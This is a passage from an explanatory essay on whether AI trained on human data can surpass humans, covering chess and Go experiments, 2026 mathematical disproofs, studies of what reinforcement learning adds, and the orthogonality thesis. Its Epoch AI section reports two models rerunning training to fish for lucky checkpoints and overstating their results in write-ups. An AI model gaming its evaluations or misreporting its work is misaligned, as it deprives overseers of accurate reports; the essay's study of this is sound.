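The team made three training sets from about a billion Lichess games, keeping only games by players rated below 1000, 1300 or 1500, and trained a network of 50 million weights on each. The networks received the moves and results as strings of characters, without the rules, the board or the players' ratings. At a temperature close to zero, the networks with ceilings of 1000 and 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500, but the network with a ceiling of 1500 did not exceed its ceiling. These ratings are approximate because they come from games against weakened versions of Stockfish, which the team had first rated against programs that imitate people. Still, the first network's gain of nearly 500 points over its ceiling is far larger than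 the uncertainty.

Most of the improvement came from a small number of positions. Lowering the temperature raised the estimated chance of winning by about two percentage points on average, but by more than five in some positions. One would expect this if weak players often play reasonably until a single blunder, and blunder in different places. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the method failed at 1500 because a 1000-rated player resembles a 1500-rated player with random errors added, while a 1500-rated player doesn't resemble a 2000-rated one in this way. The stronger players did choose less varied moves, though the team could measure this only in common positions. They also warn that their experiment shows only that errors were removed, and gives no evidence of solutions that a human expert couldn't have devised.

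### Combining what different people know

*A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a later paper by some of the same researchers, covers more than the averaging of errors. The researchers simulated writers who each knew part of a fictional world of people and places. In one experiment, 100 writers each had correct beliefs about only 20% of the facts and random false beliefs about the rest. After training on their text, GPT-2, a small, old language model, answered more than 80% of questions correctly, as long as the temperature was low. The false beliefs were scattered over many wrong answers, so the right answer was usually the most common. But as Abreu and colleagues point out, real people often share misconceptions, and then a model has to rely on the right people instead of the most popular answer.

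It can do this without identifying the experts if people write mostly about what they know. Take a doctor and a lawyer who each answer 90% of questions correctly in their own field and 30% in the other's. On a test with equal numbers of medical and legal questions, both score 60%. Now suppose the doctor wrote 90% of the medical text and the lawyer 90% of the legal text. A model that imitates this text is right on 0.9 × 90% + 0.1 × 30% = 84% of questions, even at temperature 1. If both had written equally about everything, it would score 60%. More generally, let $r_a$ and $r_b$ be the two writers' scores on a question and $g_a$ and $g_b$ their shares of the text about it. The model's score is then

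$$\frac{r_a + r_b}{2} + \frac{(r_a - r_b)(g_a - g_b)}{2}$$

so it beats the writers' average only if, over the whole test, the better-informed writer tends to write more. In the invented world, the model reached high accuracy under this condition even when each writer knew only a small fraction of the facts. Human text probably meets the condition for tax law and the repair of jet engines. It's less likely to do so for dieting, where people write a great deal whether they are well informed or not.

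A model can also answer questions that none of its sources could. One writer might know that a certain violin maker worked in Cremona, and another that Cremona lies on the river Po. A network that has stored both facts can name the river near the violin maker's workshop, though neither writer could. Training favours storing single facts and combining them because this takes less room than memorising every combination. Abreu and colleagues used such two-step questions to test whether a model could combine the knowledge of different writers, and they conclude that a model can outperform its sources only if the sources are varied enough. Their sentences all followed simple templates, so the experiments isolate the mechanism but don't show how far it extends in research, where nobody knows in advance which two facts to combine.

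### Predicting more than the writer knew

In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2023) argues that the pretraining task does not limit models to human-level ability, because predicting a text can take more ability than writing it. The web probably contains a list of numbers, each followed by its two prime factors. The person who wrote one line started with 97 and 103 and multiplied them to get 9,991. A model that reads from left to right sees 9,991 first and has to factor it to predict the primes. For primes several hundred digits long, a computer can do the multiplication in a fraction of a second, but no known method would let today's computers factor the product in a reasonable time. The answer is fully determined, so the model can reduce its loss only by becoming better at factoring.

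Ordinary text contains milder versions of the same asymmetry. Scientists write the results section of a paper after seeing the results, but a model has to predict them from the methods. *Aren't AIs only able to parrot back what humans say?*, a page on the website for Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives the example of a medical report on a patient with sudden confusion and tremors. The doctor copies the patient's ammonia level from a laboratory result. To predict whether the next word is "elevated" or "normal", a model has to estimate the level from the symptoms, so better prediction requires better diagnosis. A companion page, *How could an AI trained only on human data surpass humans?*, gives the hypothetical example of a model learning to predict the journal in which the astronomer Tycho Brahe recorded the position of Mars. Brahe never worked out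 the laws of planetary motion, but a model that had would predict his journal better.

Even mistakes can be harder to predict than to make. A student needs no skill to get a sum wrong, but predicting the exact wrong answer requires knowing the right method and how that student misapplies it. Yudkowsky compares a model that predicts such mistakes to an actress playing an error-prone character, who need not be error-prone herself.

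The argument shows that the training objective continues to reward improvement beyond the human level, but not that any network will exceed that level, since the network must be able to represent the better method and training must find it. The Brahe page acknowledges this and cites studies in which language models trained on orbits failed to apply Newton's mechanics. A network can predict many orbits fairly well using a collection of rules of thumb. Yudkowsky also writes that the task is "harder than being an actual human", and several commenters on the essay object that this compares a task with a level of ability. People also face tasks that nobody performs perfectly, such as chess, so the comparison doesn't distinguish language models from people.

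The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes (2025) raises a different objection in *Foom & Doom 2*, that Yudkowsky has human prediction in mind. People can predict an action without performing it. Someone who sees a man queueing for ice cream learns what he is doing, but joins the queue only if they want ice cream themselves. In pretraining the two are not separate, because when the next letter in a text is "a", training directly makes the model more likely to output "a" in that context, without requiring any wish to imitate. Byrnes therefore finds the image of an actress behind a mask misleading.

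This is a good objection to the actress analogy, but it doesn't affect the prime number example. A network that could factor 9,991 would have that ability whether or not anything in it resembled an actress. But the direct link between prediction and output does limit which abilities are visible, because a base model that can work out the right answer will still tend to write a wrong one when that is the likely continuation.

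### Two conjectures that fell in 2026

Mathematics is a good place to look for results beyond the human record, because mathematicians can check a proof whatever its origin. In May 2026, OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 unit distance conjecture. The conjecture concerns how many pairs among $n$ points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. A 10 × 10 grid whose neighbouring points are one unit apart has 180 such pairs. Shrinking the grid so that a chess knight's move has length one raises the number to 288, because a knight can move in more directions. Erdős used larger grids, and distances that occur in still more directions, to make the number of pairs grow slightly faster than $n$. He conjectured that no arrangement does essentially better, so the largest possible number is $n^{1+o(1)}$, where $o(1)$ shrinks to zero as $n$ grows. The model's construction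 gives at least $n^{1+\delta}$ pairs for infinitely many $n$, with a fixed $\delta$ above zero.

Nine mathematicians discussed the proof in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026). One of them, Noga Alon, thinks it fair to say that everyone working in combinatorial geometry had thought about the problem, and he describes Erdős's conjecture as the common belief. A vote among the experts would have given the wrong answer, so averaging out their errors can't explain the result.

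Combining knowledge from distant fields is a better explanation. *Stellar Colosseum* (2026) describes a system that organises many copies of a model for long research projects. After OpenAI's announcement, the system's developers ran it on the same problem, using Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro without internet access. Over 15 rounds, it carried forward partial results, objections and failed attempts. It produced a 22-page draft with the same central structure as OpenAI's proof, built on tools from algebraic number theory. Mathematicians had developed such tools long before, for other purposes. But the developers already knew that the conjecture was false, so this was an easier test than the original discovery.

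The other result concerns polynomial maps, which send each point to a new point whose coordinates are polynomials in the old ones. The Jacobian determinant of a map measures how much it stretches volume around each point. If the determinant is a constant other than zero, the map never flattens space anywhere, and points very close together always stay distinct. According to the Jacobian conjecture, which had been open since 1939, every such map over the complex numbers has a polynomial inverse, so it can't send two different points to the same place. On 19 July 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge posted a counterexample in three dimensions, found with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. With the abbreviations $u = 1+xy$ and $v = u^2z + (3u+1)y^2$, the map printed in *On the Density of Polynomial Mappings Satisfying the Jacobian Conjecture* (2026) becomes

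$$f_1 = uv, \qquad f_2 = y + 3xv, \qquad f_3 = x\,(2 - 3xy - x^2z)$$

The determinant is −2 everywhere, yet the map sends $(0, 0, -\tfrac14)$, $(1, -\tfrac32, \tfrac{13}{2})$ and $(-1, \tfrac32, \tfrac{13}{2})$ all to $(-\tfrac14, 0, 0)$. Anyone can check this by hand. For example, the last coordinate for the second point is $2 + \tfrac92 - \tfrac{13}{2} = 0$. The two-dimensional case was still open in August 2026.

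Less is known about how this example was found. Van den Essen, who had worked on the problem since 1985, writes in *An elementary way to find a counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (2026) that it was "not at all clear" how Alpöge had arrived at the map, beyond the use of AI. The paper then derives a counterexample with very elementary mathematics, so people could have found one without AI, although nobody had in 87 years. *Counterexamples to the Jacobian conjecture in dimensions greater than two* (Gao, 2026) reports that an infinite family of examples appeared one day after the first, and a geometric explanation using the tangent lines of a curve appeared three days later. *Divisors in projective bundles over the projective line* (2026) credits another early geometric explanation to Andy Jiang, who also used AI.

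Knowing whether one conjecture is true can be a great help in settling a related one. *Small Counterexamples to the Gaussian Moments Conjecture* (2026) reports that ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Pro was told in its prompt that the Jacobian conjecture was false and asked whether a small counterexample to a related conjecture might therefore exist. The model constructed one without further human help. Before July, most of the effort on such a problem could have gone into trying to prove the conjecture.

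Constructions disproved both conjectures, and searching through many unlikely candidates is a good way to find a construction. The models had also learned from more than human text, since developers train commercial models of this kind with reinforcement learning after pretraining. The results show that a system built on human data can find things no human had found, but not how much of this came from prediction and how much from later training and long computation.

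### A training method the models had not seen

The same Claude Fable 5 did badly on a different kind of research problem. The research group Epoch AI tested whether a model could discover a machine-learning method as good as a recent human one (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). Epoch gave each of two models, Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, 3,000 hours on graphics processors, the chips that run AI training. Each model had to invent a technique for the later stages of training that would beat a strong existing baseline, run the experiments and write up the results, all without internet access. Epoch compared their techniques with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The paper describing that method was too recent for either model to have seen.

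GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of the human method's improvement on a generous reading, or 15% after accounting for how much its technique slowed training. Even that small gain seems to have come from methods it already knew. Fable 5's technique didn't improve performance. Both models then repeated nearly identical training runs so that chance would sometimes produce a higher score, and their reasoning shows they recognised this would inflate their results. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the network that happened to score well. Both write-ups overstated how effective and original the techniques were.

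Lack of ideas was only part of the difficulty. Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, had probably seen the paper in training. Astra partly rebuilt the paper's method and scored higher than any other model, but still fell short of the original. Fable 5.1 also tried, but gave up after several failed experiments. The AI company Prime Intellect ran a similar offline test with models that included Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. No run produced a fundamentally new method, and everything that worked resembled techniques in the literature.

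One task can't settle what models are able to invent, and many human teams with the same budget would also have failed to match the published success that Epoch used for comparison. The contrast with the Jacobian result is still informative, because the two kinds of work are checked differently. A few lines of algebra show whether a proposed counterexample is correct, but testing a training method requires expensive experiments with noisy results, so a researcher must judge which ideas deserve a test and which improvements are real. The models' own reports suggest that they were weak at this, or at least didn't apply that judgement to their own work. Another difference is that people chose the Jacobian problem and announced the one attempt that succeeded, while Epoch reported everything its models did.

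### Could sealed-off models build new sciences?

Individual discoveries are also a smaller achievement than what humanity has done as a whole. In 30,000 BC nobody had writing, algebra or chemistry, and people developed all of them without outside instruction. In the discussion under *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026), Byrnes proposes a thought experiment about whether language models could do the same. Millions of copies of a model spend the equivalent of thousands of years in a sealed box with a virtual world to explore. Would they develop new sciences that build on one another, as human sciences do?

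Byrnes thinks this is impossible for language models as we know them. The new knowledge has to be stored either in the context window, which is the text a model can take in at one time, or in the weights. The context window could hold textbooks written inside the box, but Byrnes believes that models handle a large body of interlinked ideas badly when nothing like it is in their weights. Continually updating the weights requires a way to choose which ideas to keep. If the models keep whatever they rate as correct, Byrnes expects errors to build up until the whole process fails. The choice would have to depend on how well the ideas work, and Byrnes argues elsewhere in the essay that this kind of learning also makes ruthless goals likely.

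Byrnes's essay *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse* illustrates what the box would need with mathematicians who spend a month locked in a building with pens and paper and come out knowing more mathematics. They generate ideas, select the good ones, and build further ideas on those. Models can already generate ideas. In mathematics, a program that checks formal proofs can do the selecting, just as the rules of Go did for AlphaGo Zero, which learned without any human games. But people built mathematics for thousands of years without proof checkers, by developing a sense of which ideas are coherent. Law and economics have no automatic checker, so models in the box would need a similar sense, and it would have to improve as they worked.

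One commenter objects that the problem Byrnes describes is a failure to imitate people. Humans invented writing, so a perfect imitator of humans would eventually invent writing too. If models in the box would not, they imitate people badly, and better imitation might fix the problem. On this view, imitation could achieve at least as much as humanity as a whole could.

Byrnes replies that imitating what a person knows is different from imitating how they learn. A model can write like Joe today, or like Joe after a month of studying category theory, a branch of abstract mathematics. If it were trained on the diaries of a thousand people who spent a month on the subject, it would learn category theory and beginners' usual misunderstandings. But Byrnes doubts that it would learn a way of learning that carried over to a subject nobody had yet invented.

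The commenter then asks whether good notes could replace learning, so that people who forgot everything after an hour could still invent things. Byrnes answers by imagining a relay of intelligent adults from a century before linear algebra, each of whom works for one hour, leaves notes for the next and never returns. Linear algebra has dozens of interlocking concepts, such as rank, bases and eigenvectors, and a newcomer needs far more than an hour to become fluent in them. However many people took part, each would run out of time before learning enough to add anything new.

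The relay is persuasive about people, but it assumes that a model absorbs new concepts from notes as slowly as a person does. A model can read a long textbook in minutes. Experiments would have to show whether it can then use the concepts as fluently as those in its weights, and the answer may change between model generations. The 15 rounds of *Stellar Colosseum* show that notes can carry a project forward, but the number theory it relied on was already in Gemini's training data. A more direct test would let a model develop a subject of its own over many sessions and then give its notes to a fresh copy. If, with the same amount of computation, the copy could solve problems that the original couldn't solve at the start, knowledge would have accumulated without any new human data.

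## How much capability reinforcement learning adds

A program has already learned to play the board game Go without any human data. An earlier program, DeepMind's AlphaGo, which beat the champion Lee Sedol in March 2016, started from human games. Its developers trained one network to predict the moves of human experts, then improved it by reinforcement learning. They trained a second network to predict who would win when the first played against itself, and a search program used both networks to look ahead. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) described AlphaGo Zero, which learned only from games against itself.

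AlphaGo Zero began with random weights and random moves. In each position, a search guided by its network ran 1,600 simulations and gave every legal move a probability. These probabilities usually favoured stronger moves than the network's own probabilities did. Training then moved the network's probabilities towards those from the search, and its prediction of the winner towards the game's result. This is amortisation, as in the chess experiment with Stockfish, except that the network learned from the program's own search, which became stronger as the network improved.

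After three days and 4.9 million games, AlphaGo Zero beat the version that had defeated Lee by 100 games to 0. AlphaGo Zero also had a better network design, so that score doesn't isolate the effect of human data. Silver and colleagues found that two of the design changes were worth about 600 rating points each, so they trained a network of the same design to predict human experts' moves. This network was stronger at first and remained better at predicting professional moves, but the self-taught program was beating it within 24 hours of training. A larger AlphaGo Zero, trained for 40 days, also beat AlphaGo Master by 89 games to 11. AlphaGo Master used the same basic method, but with human games and hand-written features added.

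Human games gave a Go program a head start, but no lasting advantage. AlphaGo Zero rediscovered corner sequences that professionals play and later preferred variants that nobody had known. It was slow to learn "ladders", a capturing pattern that people learn early. Silver and Hassabis (2017) write in *AlphaGo Zero* that the program accumulated thousands of years of human knowledge in a few days.

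Go is unusually well suited to this kind of learning. The rules determine who has won, a computer can play millions of games, and the search gives the network a target at every move. The first three days of training used 700,000 batches of 2,048 positions, or about 1.4 billion examples, each with a recommended probability for every legal move. By contrast, a language model learning to fix the 29 February crash might read files and edit code for an hour and then be told only whether the tests passed.

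### Counting the bits

*The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), an Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative essay by the philosopher Toby Ord, estimates the size of this difference. Ord counts in bits, where one bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. A model that chooses among 100,000 possible tokens can gain at most about 16 bits from the token that actually came next. Once the model has learned how common each token is, the figure falls to about 11. For most of pretraining, the context makes the next token so predictable that only about 3 bits remain.

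In pass-or-fail RL, the model gets one result per attempt. If it succeeds with probability $p$, the result carries on average

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits. That is 1 bit when half of all attempts succeed, 0.47 when one in ten does, and 0.08 when one in a hundred does. An attempt can also be very long. DeepSeek-R1, an open reasoning model, used about 12,000 tokens on each competition mathematics problem when it first came out, and a later version used 23,000. For software tasks that take a person an hour or two, Ord guesses a million.

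| Training signal | Bits gained | Tokens processed | Bits per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next token, start of pretraining | up to 16 | 1 | up to 16 |
| Next token, most of pretraining | about 3 | 1 | about 3 |
| Pass or fail on a mathematics problem | up to 1 | 10,000 | up to 0.0001 |
| Pass or fail on a long software task | up to 1 | 1,000,000 | up to 0.000001 |

Suppose a developer uses 10 trillion tokens for pretraining and another 10 trillion for RL, in attempts of 10,000 tokens each. Pretraining then provides about 30 trillion bits. RL provides at most a billion bits, or about 0.003% of the total, although it uses half the tokens.

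These figures are upper limits because, as Ord notes, a model may learn much less than a signal contains. Ord also notes that a score for partial success can carry more than one bit, and that much of the information in pretraining data has little value, such as the exact wording of a hasty forum comment. The number of bits also doesn't measure how much the weights change. After a successful attempt, training makes every token of it more probable, so a single bit of feedback can cause a large change.

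Ord suggests that RL has nevertheless worked so well because the missing information limits the breadth of a model's abilities more than their depth. DeepMind's early game-playing programs became superhuman at single games, but training on one game usually made it harder for them to learn another. Pretraining covers every subject people write about, from particle physics to fashion advice, so earlier models had abilities that their developers hadn't noticed. Ord expects fewer such surprises from RL. The information count makes this plausible, but only tests on subjects outside the RL training can confirm it.

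Another way of counting starts from a model's chance of solving one particular problem. Suppose random tokens would solve it once in $10^{100}$ attempts, a base model once in 1,000, and the same model after RL nine times in ten. If each doubling of the chance counts as one bit, the two stages contribute

$$\log_2\frac{10^{-3}}{10^{-100}} \approx 322 \quad\text{and}\quad \log_2\frac{0.9}{10^{-3}} \approx 10$$

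bits. Pretraining gets 97% of the credit. The probabilities are invented, but most problems with a long answer would give a lopsided split, because random tokens almost never form even a sentence. This is also the weakness of the measure. Many of the 322 bits are for spelling, grammar and the general form of an answer, which a model with no talent for the problem would have too. And the last 10 bits turn a program that almost always fails into one that people can rely on.

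### What 26 bytes can change

A small amount of information can be enough if all of it concerns the task. Pretraining on the bug report about 29 February teaches a model how the user spells, which version of the program they had and how the developer signs off, along with the few lines that determine whether the patch works. A test result concerns only the patch. *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) explains why this helps. Over many attempts, the features that matter for success appear more often in the successful attempts, while irrelevant features appear equally often in successful and failed ones and cancel out. A model that learns from a demonstration has no such comparison, so it has to learn the irrelevant features too.

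One study tested how little of a model has to change for RL to improve it. It kept the 7.6 billion weights of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct fixed and trained only 13 extra numbers, 26 bytes in total, that controlled the strength of a few preset adjustments throughout the network. RL on school-level word problems raised the model's accuracy from 76% to 91%, while fine-tuning the same 13 numbers on example solutions raised it to only 83%. With 120 numbers, RL reached 95% and fine-tuning 84%.

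Part of this gain may have little to do with reasoning. Morris and colleagues also list a score of 88.2% for the model before RL, taken from an earlier study that used the same kind of problems but a different set-up. Some of the rise from 76% could therefore come from learning what form of answer the test expects. The results on harder problems are more convincing. Averaged over six sets of mathematics problems, the model scored 40.3% before RL, 50.1% after RL on 13 numbers and 55.2% after RL on all its weights. Training just those 13 numbers, which take up 26 bytes, produced about two thirds of the improvement from training all the weights.

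This update is 26 bytes, or 208 bits, while pretraining offers trillions of bits, so the share of information that a training stage provides is clearly a poor guide to the share of ability it adds. But 26 bytes is too small to hold the rules of algebra, so the update can only change how the model uses what its other weights already contain. Morris and colleagues found that larger models needed smaller updates. AlphaGo Zero had nothing to build on and played millions of games, whereas RL on a language model can work much faster because the base model is already close to doing the task.

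### Solving a problem once in 256 attempts

If RL mostly brings out what a base model can already do, the base model should solve the same problems as the RL-trained model when it gets enough attempts. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested this with pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts. If a model solves a problem with probability $p$ on each attempt, its chance of at least one success is $1-(1-p)^k$.

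The share of problems a model solves at least once in many attempts can differ greatly from its average accuracy. Suppose a base model solves one problem in 10% of attempts and another in 2%, and reinforcement learning changes these rates to 95% and zero. Average accuracy rises from 6% to 47.5%. But with 256 attempts at each problem, the base model will almost certainly solve both, while the trained model will solve only the first.

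Yue and colleagues found this pattern when they compared base models of 7 to 32 billion weights with versions trained by RL, on six sets of mathematics problems. The trained models did better on a single attempt, but the base models overtook them somewhere in the tens or hundreds of attempts. On one set, the largest base model solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained counterpart when both had 128 attempts. Over one training run, accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved within 256 attempts fell.

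Lucky guesses could produce such a result, since a model can reach the right number by bad reasoning. The team therefore read the solutions to the hardest word problems that each model had solved. The base model had at least one valid solution for 24 of its 25 problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. Programming tasks, where a guess has almost no chance of passing every test, showed the same pattern. For two competition problems, the team also checked the probability the base model assigned to the trained model's solutions, which was about the same as for its own more typical answers. Two problems are too few to support a general claim, but the finding is consistent with the other results.

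Someone who uses a base model in this way needs to recognise the one good answer among 256. This is easy with a test suite but not for most other work, so equal pass@k scores don't mean that the two models are equally useful. Pass@k is better suited to studying where an ability came from. Shah and colleagues define a model as already having a capability if a little training quickly brings it out, and much of what Yue and colleagues observed fits that definition. Yue and colleagues leave open whether far more RL, or training that lets a model act over many steps, would give a different result.

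### Problems the base model never solves

Liu and colleagues (2025) at NVIDIA came to the opposite conclusion in *ProRL*. They trained for longer and included unfamiliar kinds of reasoning tasks. They reported that the trained model could solve some problems that the base model could not solve in any number of attempts, though their published curves stop at 256 attempts.

A model may fail every attempt at a problem even if it has the skills the problem requires. Suppose a problem takes 20 steps and a base model gets each one right 10% of the time. Its chance of getting all 20 right is $0.1^{20}$, or one in a hundred billion billion, so no practical number of attempts would produce a success. If RL raises each step to 95%, the chance of solving the problem becomes $0.95^{20}$, about 36%. This is a new ability if we count solved problems, although the model is only doing more reliably the steps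 it could already do. By the bit count used in the earlier example, RL would now contribute about 65 bits instead of 10, only because the problem is longer.

The base model does need to succeed sometimes, since pass-or-fail RL has nothing to reinforce when every attempt fails. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) points out that the problems most in need of new reasoning therefore provide no training signal. It argues that a curriculum, in which a model works up to harder problems, can overcome this.

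An experiment with artificial data helps to explain why studies disagree. Nobody knows exactly what data a commercial base model was trained on, so Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, pretrained their own small networks of 100 million weights on generated word problems that took 2 to 10 arithmetic operations. They then trained the networks with RL on problems of various lengths and counted an answer as correct only if every step was right.

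On problems of up to 10 operations, RL improved accuracy on a single attempt but not the share solved within 128 attempts, as in the study of Yue and colleagues. When the networks trained on problems of 11 to 14 operations, which they had never seen but could occasionally solve, they did solve more within 128 attempts, both at that length and at 15 to 20 operations, where the base model had almost always failed. The largest gain was 42%. Training on problems that were much too hard didn't have this effect.

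In another test, Zhang, Neubig and Yue varied how much of the pretraining data used a new setting, which put the same arithmetic in a different kind of story. RL failed to carry the skill over to the new setting when it made up none or 0.1% of the data, but succeeded, even on the longest problems, when it made up 1%. Pretraining had to supply the parts of a solution, but RL could combine them into solutions longer than any in the pretraining data.

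Yue and colleagues used standard mathematics and programming tests. Web text covers these subjects thoroughly, so judging by this experiment, we would expect little expansion on them. Evidence from larger models also suggests that the base model matters. According to *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026), Qwen models, whose pretraining included a lot of relevant mathematics and science, kept improving with few examples or unreliable scores. Llama models didn't, and neither did Qwen models on problems about graphs. The models that failed to generalise were memorising, and often wrote reasoning that didn't justify their correct answers.

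RL might add more on tasks that involve many steps and provide new information along the way. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 7 billion weights to answer questions by searching a set of documents. Some questions required two searches in sequence, such as finding a film's director and then looking up that person's nationality. With 64 attempts per question, the base model solved 77 of 100 such questions and the RL-trained model solved 81. A model fine-tuned on expert examples for the same training questions solved 73.

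Zhai and colleagues conclude that RL enlarged what the agent can do, but the gain is small. Five questions became solvable and one was lost. On mathematics, which the training had left out, three problems became solvable and three were lost, so changes of almost this size occur without any real effect. Chance could also make a question look newly solvable, since one that the base model answers correctly in 1% of attempts would go unsolved in 64 attempts more than half the time. The evidence that RL did better than fine-tuning is stronger, since the RL model solved nine questions that the fine-tuned model didn't and missed only one that the fine-tuned model solved. Zhai and colleagues' own analysis also suggests that RL made existing strategies more common instead of producing new ones, and mainly improved how the agent used what it had found. The mathematics score stayed at 84 out of 100,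 as Ord's hypothesis about breadth would predict, though training on 200 questions is a very small test of it.

### Knowing when to check and when to go back

Counting solved problems gives little information about what RL changed in the model. To investigate this, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, tried to rebuild a trained model's ability from its base model. They used the trained model's internal activity to sort the sentences in its solutions into 5 to 15 kinds of reasoning, such as checking a result, going back to an earlier step and setting a smaller goal. For each kind, they found an adjustment to the base model's internal activity that made the base model reason that way.

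They then combined the two models, with the base model writing the solution. Wherever the models would have chosen different next tokens, the trained model's activity determined which kind of reasoning should come next, and the matching adjustment pushed the base model towards it. The trained model thus mainly controlled when each kind of reasoning was used, while the base model had to do the reasoning.

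Across four pairs in which the second model had learned by RL alone, this hybrid recovered about 76% of the difference in accuracy. It recovered only 11% for four models that had learned by imitating DeepSeek-R1's solutions. The table shows results for three models trained from the same base, Qwen2.5-32B. QwQ-32B learned from examples first and then by RL. The base scores differ slightly because they come from separate runs.

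| How the model learned | Problems | Base | Hybrid | Trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RL only | School-level | 69.5% | 95.5% | 97.2% |
| RL only | Harder mathematics | 61.1% | 81.8% | 95.8% |
| Imitation of DeepSeek-R1 | School-level | 69.4% | 78.4% | 97.6% |
| Imitation of DeepSeek-R1 | Harder mathematics | 61.0% | 66.4% | 97.5% |
| Examples, then RL (QwQ-32B) | School-level | 69.7% | 77.9% | 97.9% |
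| Examples, then RL (QwQ-32B) | Harder mathematics | 60.9% | 66.3% | 98.3% |

The timing mattered. When Venhoff and colleagues applied a random kind of reasoning instead of the one the trained model indicated, recovery in two of the RL pairs fell from about 77% to between 20% and 28%. They conclude that RL mainly teaches a model when to use skills it already has, while imitating a stronger model can teach new ones.

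Small models and easy problems raise the average to 76%. For the two larger RL-trained models, the hybrid recovered only about half of the difference on harder mathematics. The rest may be new skill, or something that a dozen fixed adjustments can't express. The same doubt applies to the low figure for imitation, as Venhoff and colleagues acknowledge. Commercial models usually learn from selected examples before RL, as QwQ-32B did, so the results for RL alone may not describe them well.

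A later experiment replaced single tokens instead of internal activity. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compared a base model of 4 billion weights with a version of it trained by RL. On 120 problems from a difficult American school competition, the base model was right 10.0% of the time and the trained model 19.3%. The team then let the base model write the solutions, but inserted the trained model's first choice of token wherever it differed from the base model's. These replacements, at about 4% of positions, raised accuracy to 18.4%, which is about nine tenths of the improvement from RL.

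Some of the effect came from the first word. The trained model nearly always began with "Alright", and forcing the base model to start the same way raised its accuracy to 13.2%. Later choices contributed more, and inserting words such as "Wait" by a fixed rule didn't reproduce their effect. The 4% share may understate the influence of the inserted tokens, because each one changes everything the base model writes afterwards. The solutions also became almost twice as long.

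Zhang, Lu and colleagues also tested whether RL only makes the base model's likely outputs even more likely, much as a lower temperature does. They used a sampling method that favours whole answers to which the base model assigns high probability. On an easier set of problems, this raised accuracy from 71.1% to 73.5%, compared with 84.4% after RL, and on the competition problems it brought no consistent gain. The method also produced more solutions that ended without an answer, which may partly explain the weak results. Still, the result counts against the simplest version of the view that RL adds nothing. At the decisive points, the trained model favoured tokens that were not the base model's most probable ones.

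The same experiment suggests that RL doesn't have to narrow a model's range as much as Yue and colleagues observed. With 256 attempts, the base model with inserted tokens solved 67.5% of the competition problems, compared with 61.4% for the trained model.

For models of this size, the experiments agree that pretraining supplies the knowledge and most of the individual reasoning steps, and that RL teaches the model to choose among those steps. Where the base model already succeeds occasionally, better choices can add up to solutions that the base model would almost never produce. It is uncertain how well this describes the leading commercial models, because none of these studies used a model with more than 32 billion weights, and companies that train much larger models rarely release the base versions needed for this comparison.

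A model can also learn things by imitation that did not come from people. The models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 learned only by imitation, but part of what they imitated was a way of reasoning that DeepSeek-R1 had developed through RL. Pretraining data can contain such material too. The second phase of Olmo 3's pretraining already included worked reasoning, and Morris and colleagues mention that Qwen's pretraining data may have included examples similar to the test problems. A comparison between a base model and its RL-trained version counts all of this as imitation, even when another model first found it by trial and error. As developers train on more model-written text, such comparisons will increasingly overstate how much of a model's ability came from people.

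## What the orthogonality thesis claims and what it leaves open

The orthogonality thesis denies that ability alone improves a system's goals, whether that ability comes from human text, another model's reasoning or the system's own trial and error. Many people expect that enough ability would improve them. They think a machine that understood science, history and human feelings better than we do would surely notice that some aims are pointless or cruel, and would give them up.

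Bostrom (2012) states the thesis in *The Superintelligent Will*: "Intelligence and final goals are orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary." On a graph with intelligence on one axis and final goals on the other, nearly every point would represent a possible agent. A highly intelligent AI could want only to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, or to make as many paperclips as possible.

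Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general". Means-ends reasoning is working out which actions would bring about a given result. The definition doesn't include judging which results are worth having. Bostrom illustrates the difference with an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who imagined a man who cares about future pain in the ordinary way except when it will fall on a Tuesday. The man would choose agony next Tuesday over a slight ache on Wednesday. Parfit considers this preference irrational, and Bostrom takes no position on that. But the man could be excellent at forecasting his pains and at moving every painful appointment to a Tuesday, and intelligence in Bostrom's sense requires only such skills.

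The thesis has some exceptions, none of which depends on whether a goal is good or sensible. A very simple mind couldn't store a very complicated goal, and an intelligent agent that wanted to be unintelligent wouldn't stay intelligent for long. Armstrong's *General Purpose Intelligence* also excludes goals so complex that an agent would need twenty years each time it checked what it wanted.

### Arguments that such agents could exist

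The simplest argument starts from how planning works. A planner predicts what each available action would lead to, ranks the predicted outcomes and picks the action with the best prospects. In symbols, it chooses

$$a^* = \arg\max_a \sum_s P(s\mid a)\,U(s)$$

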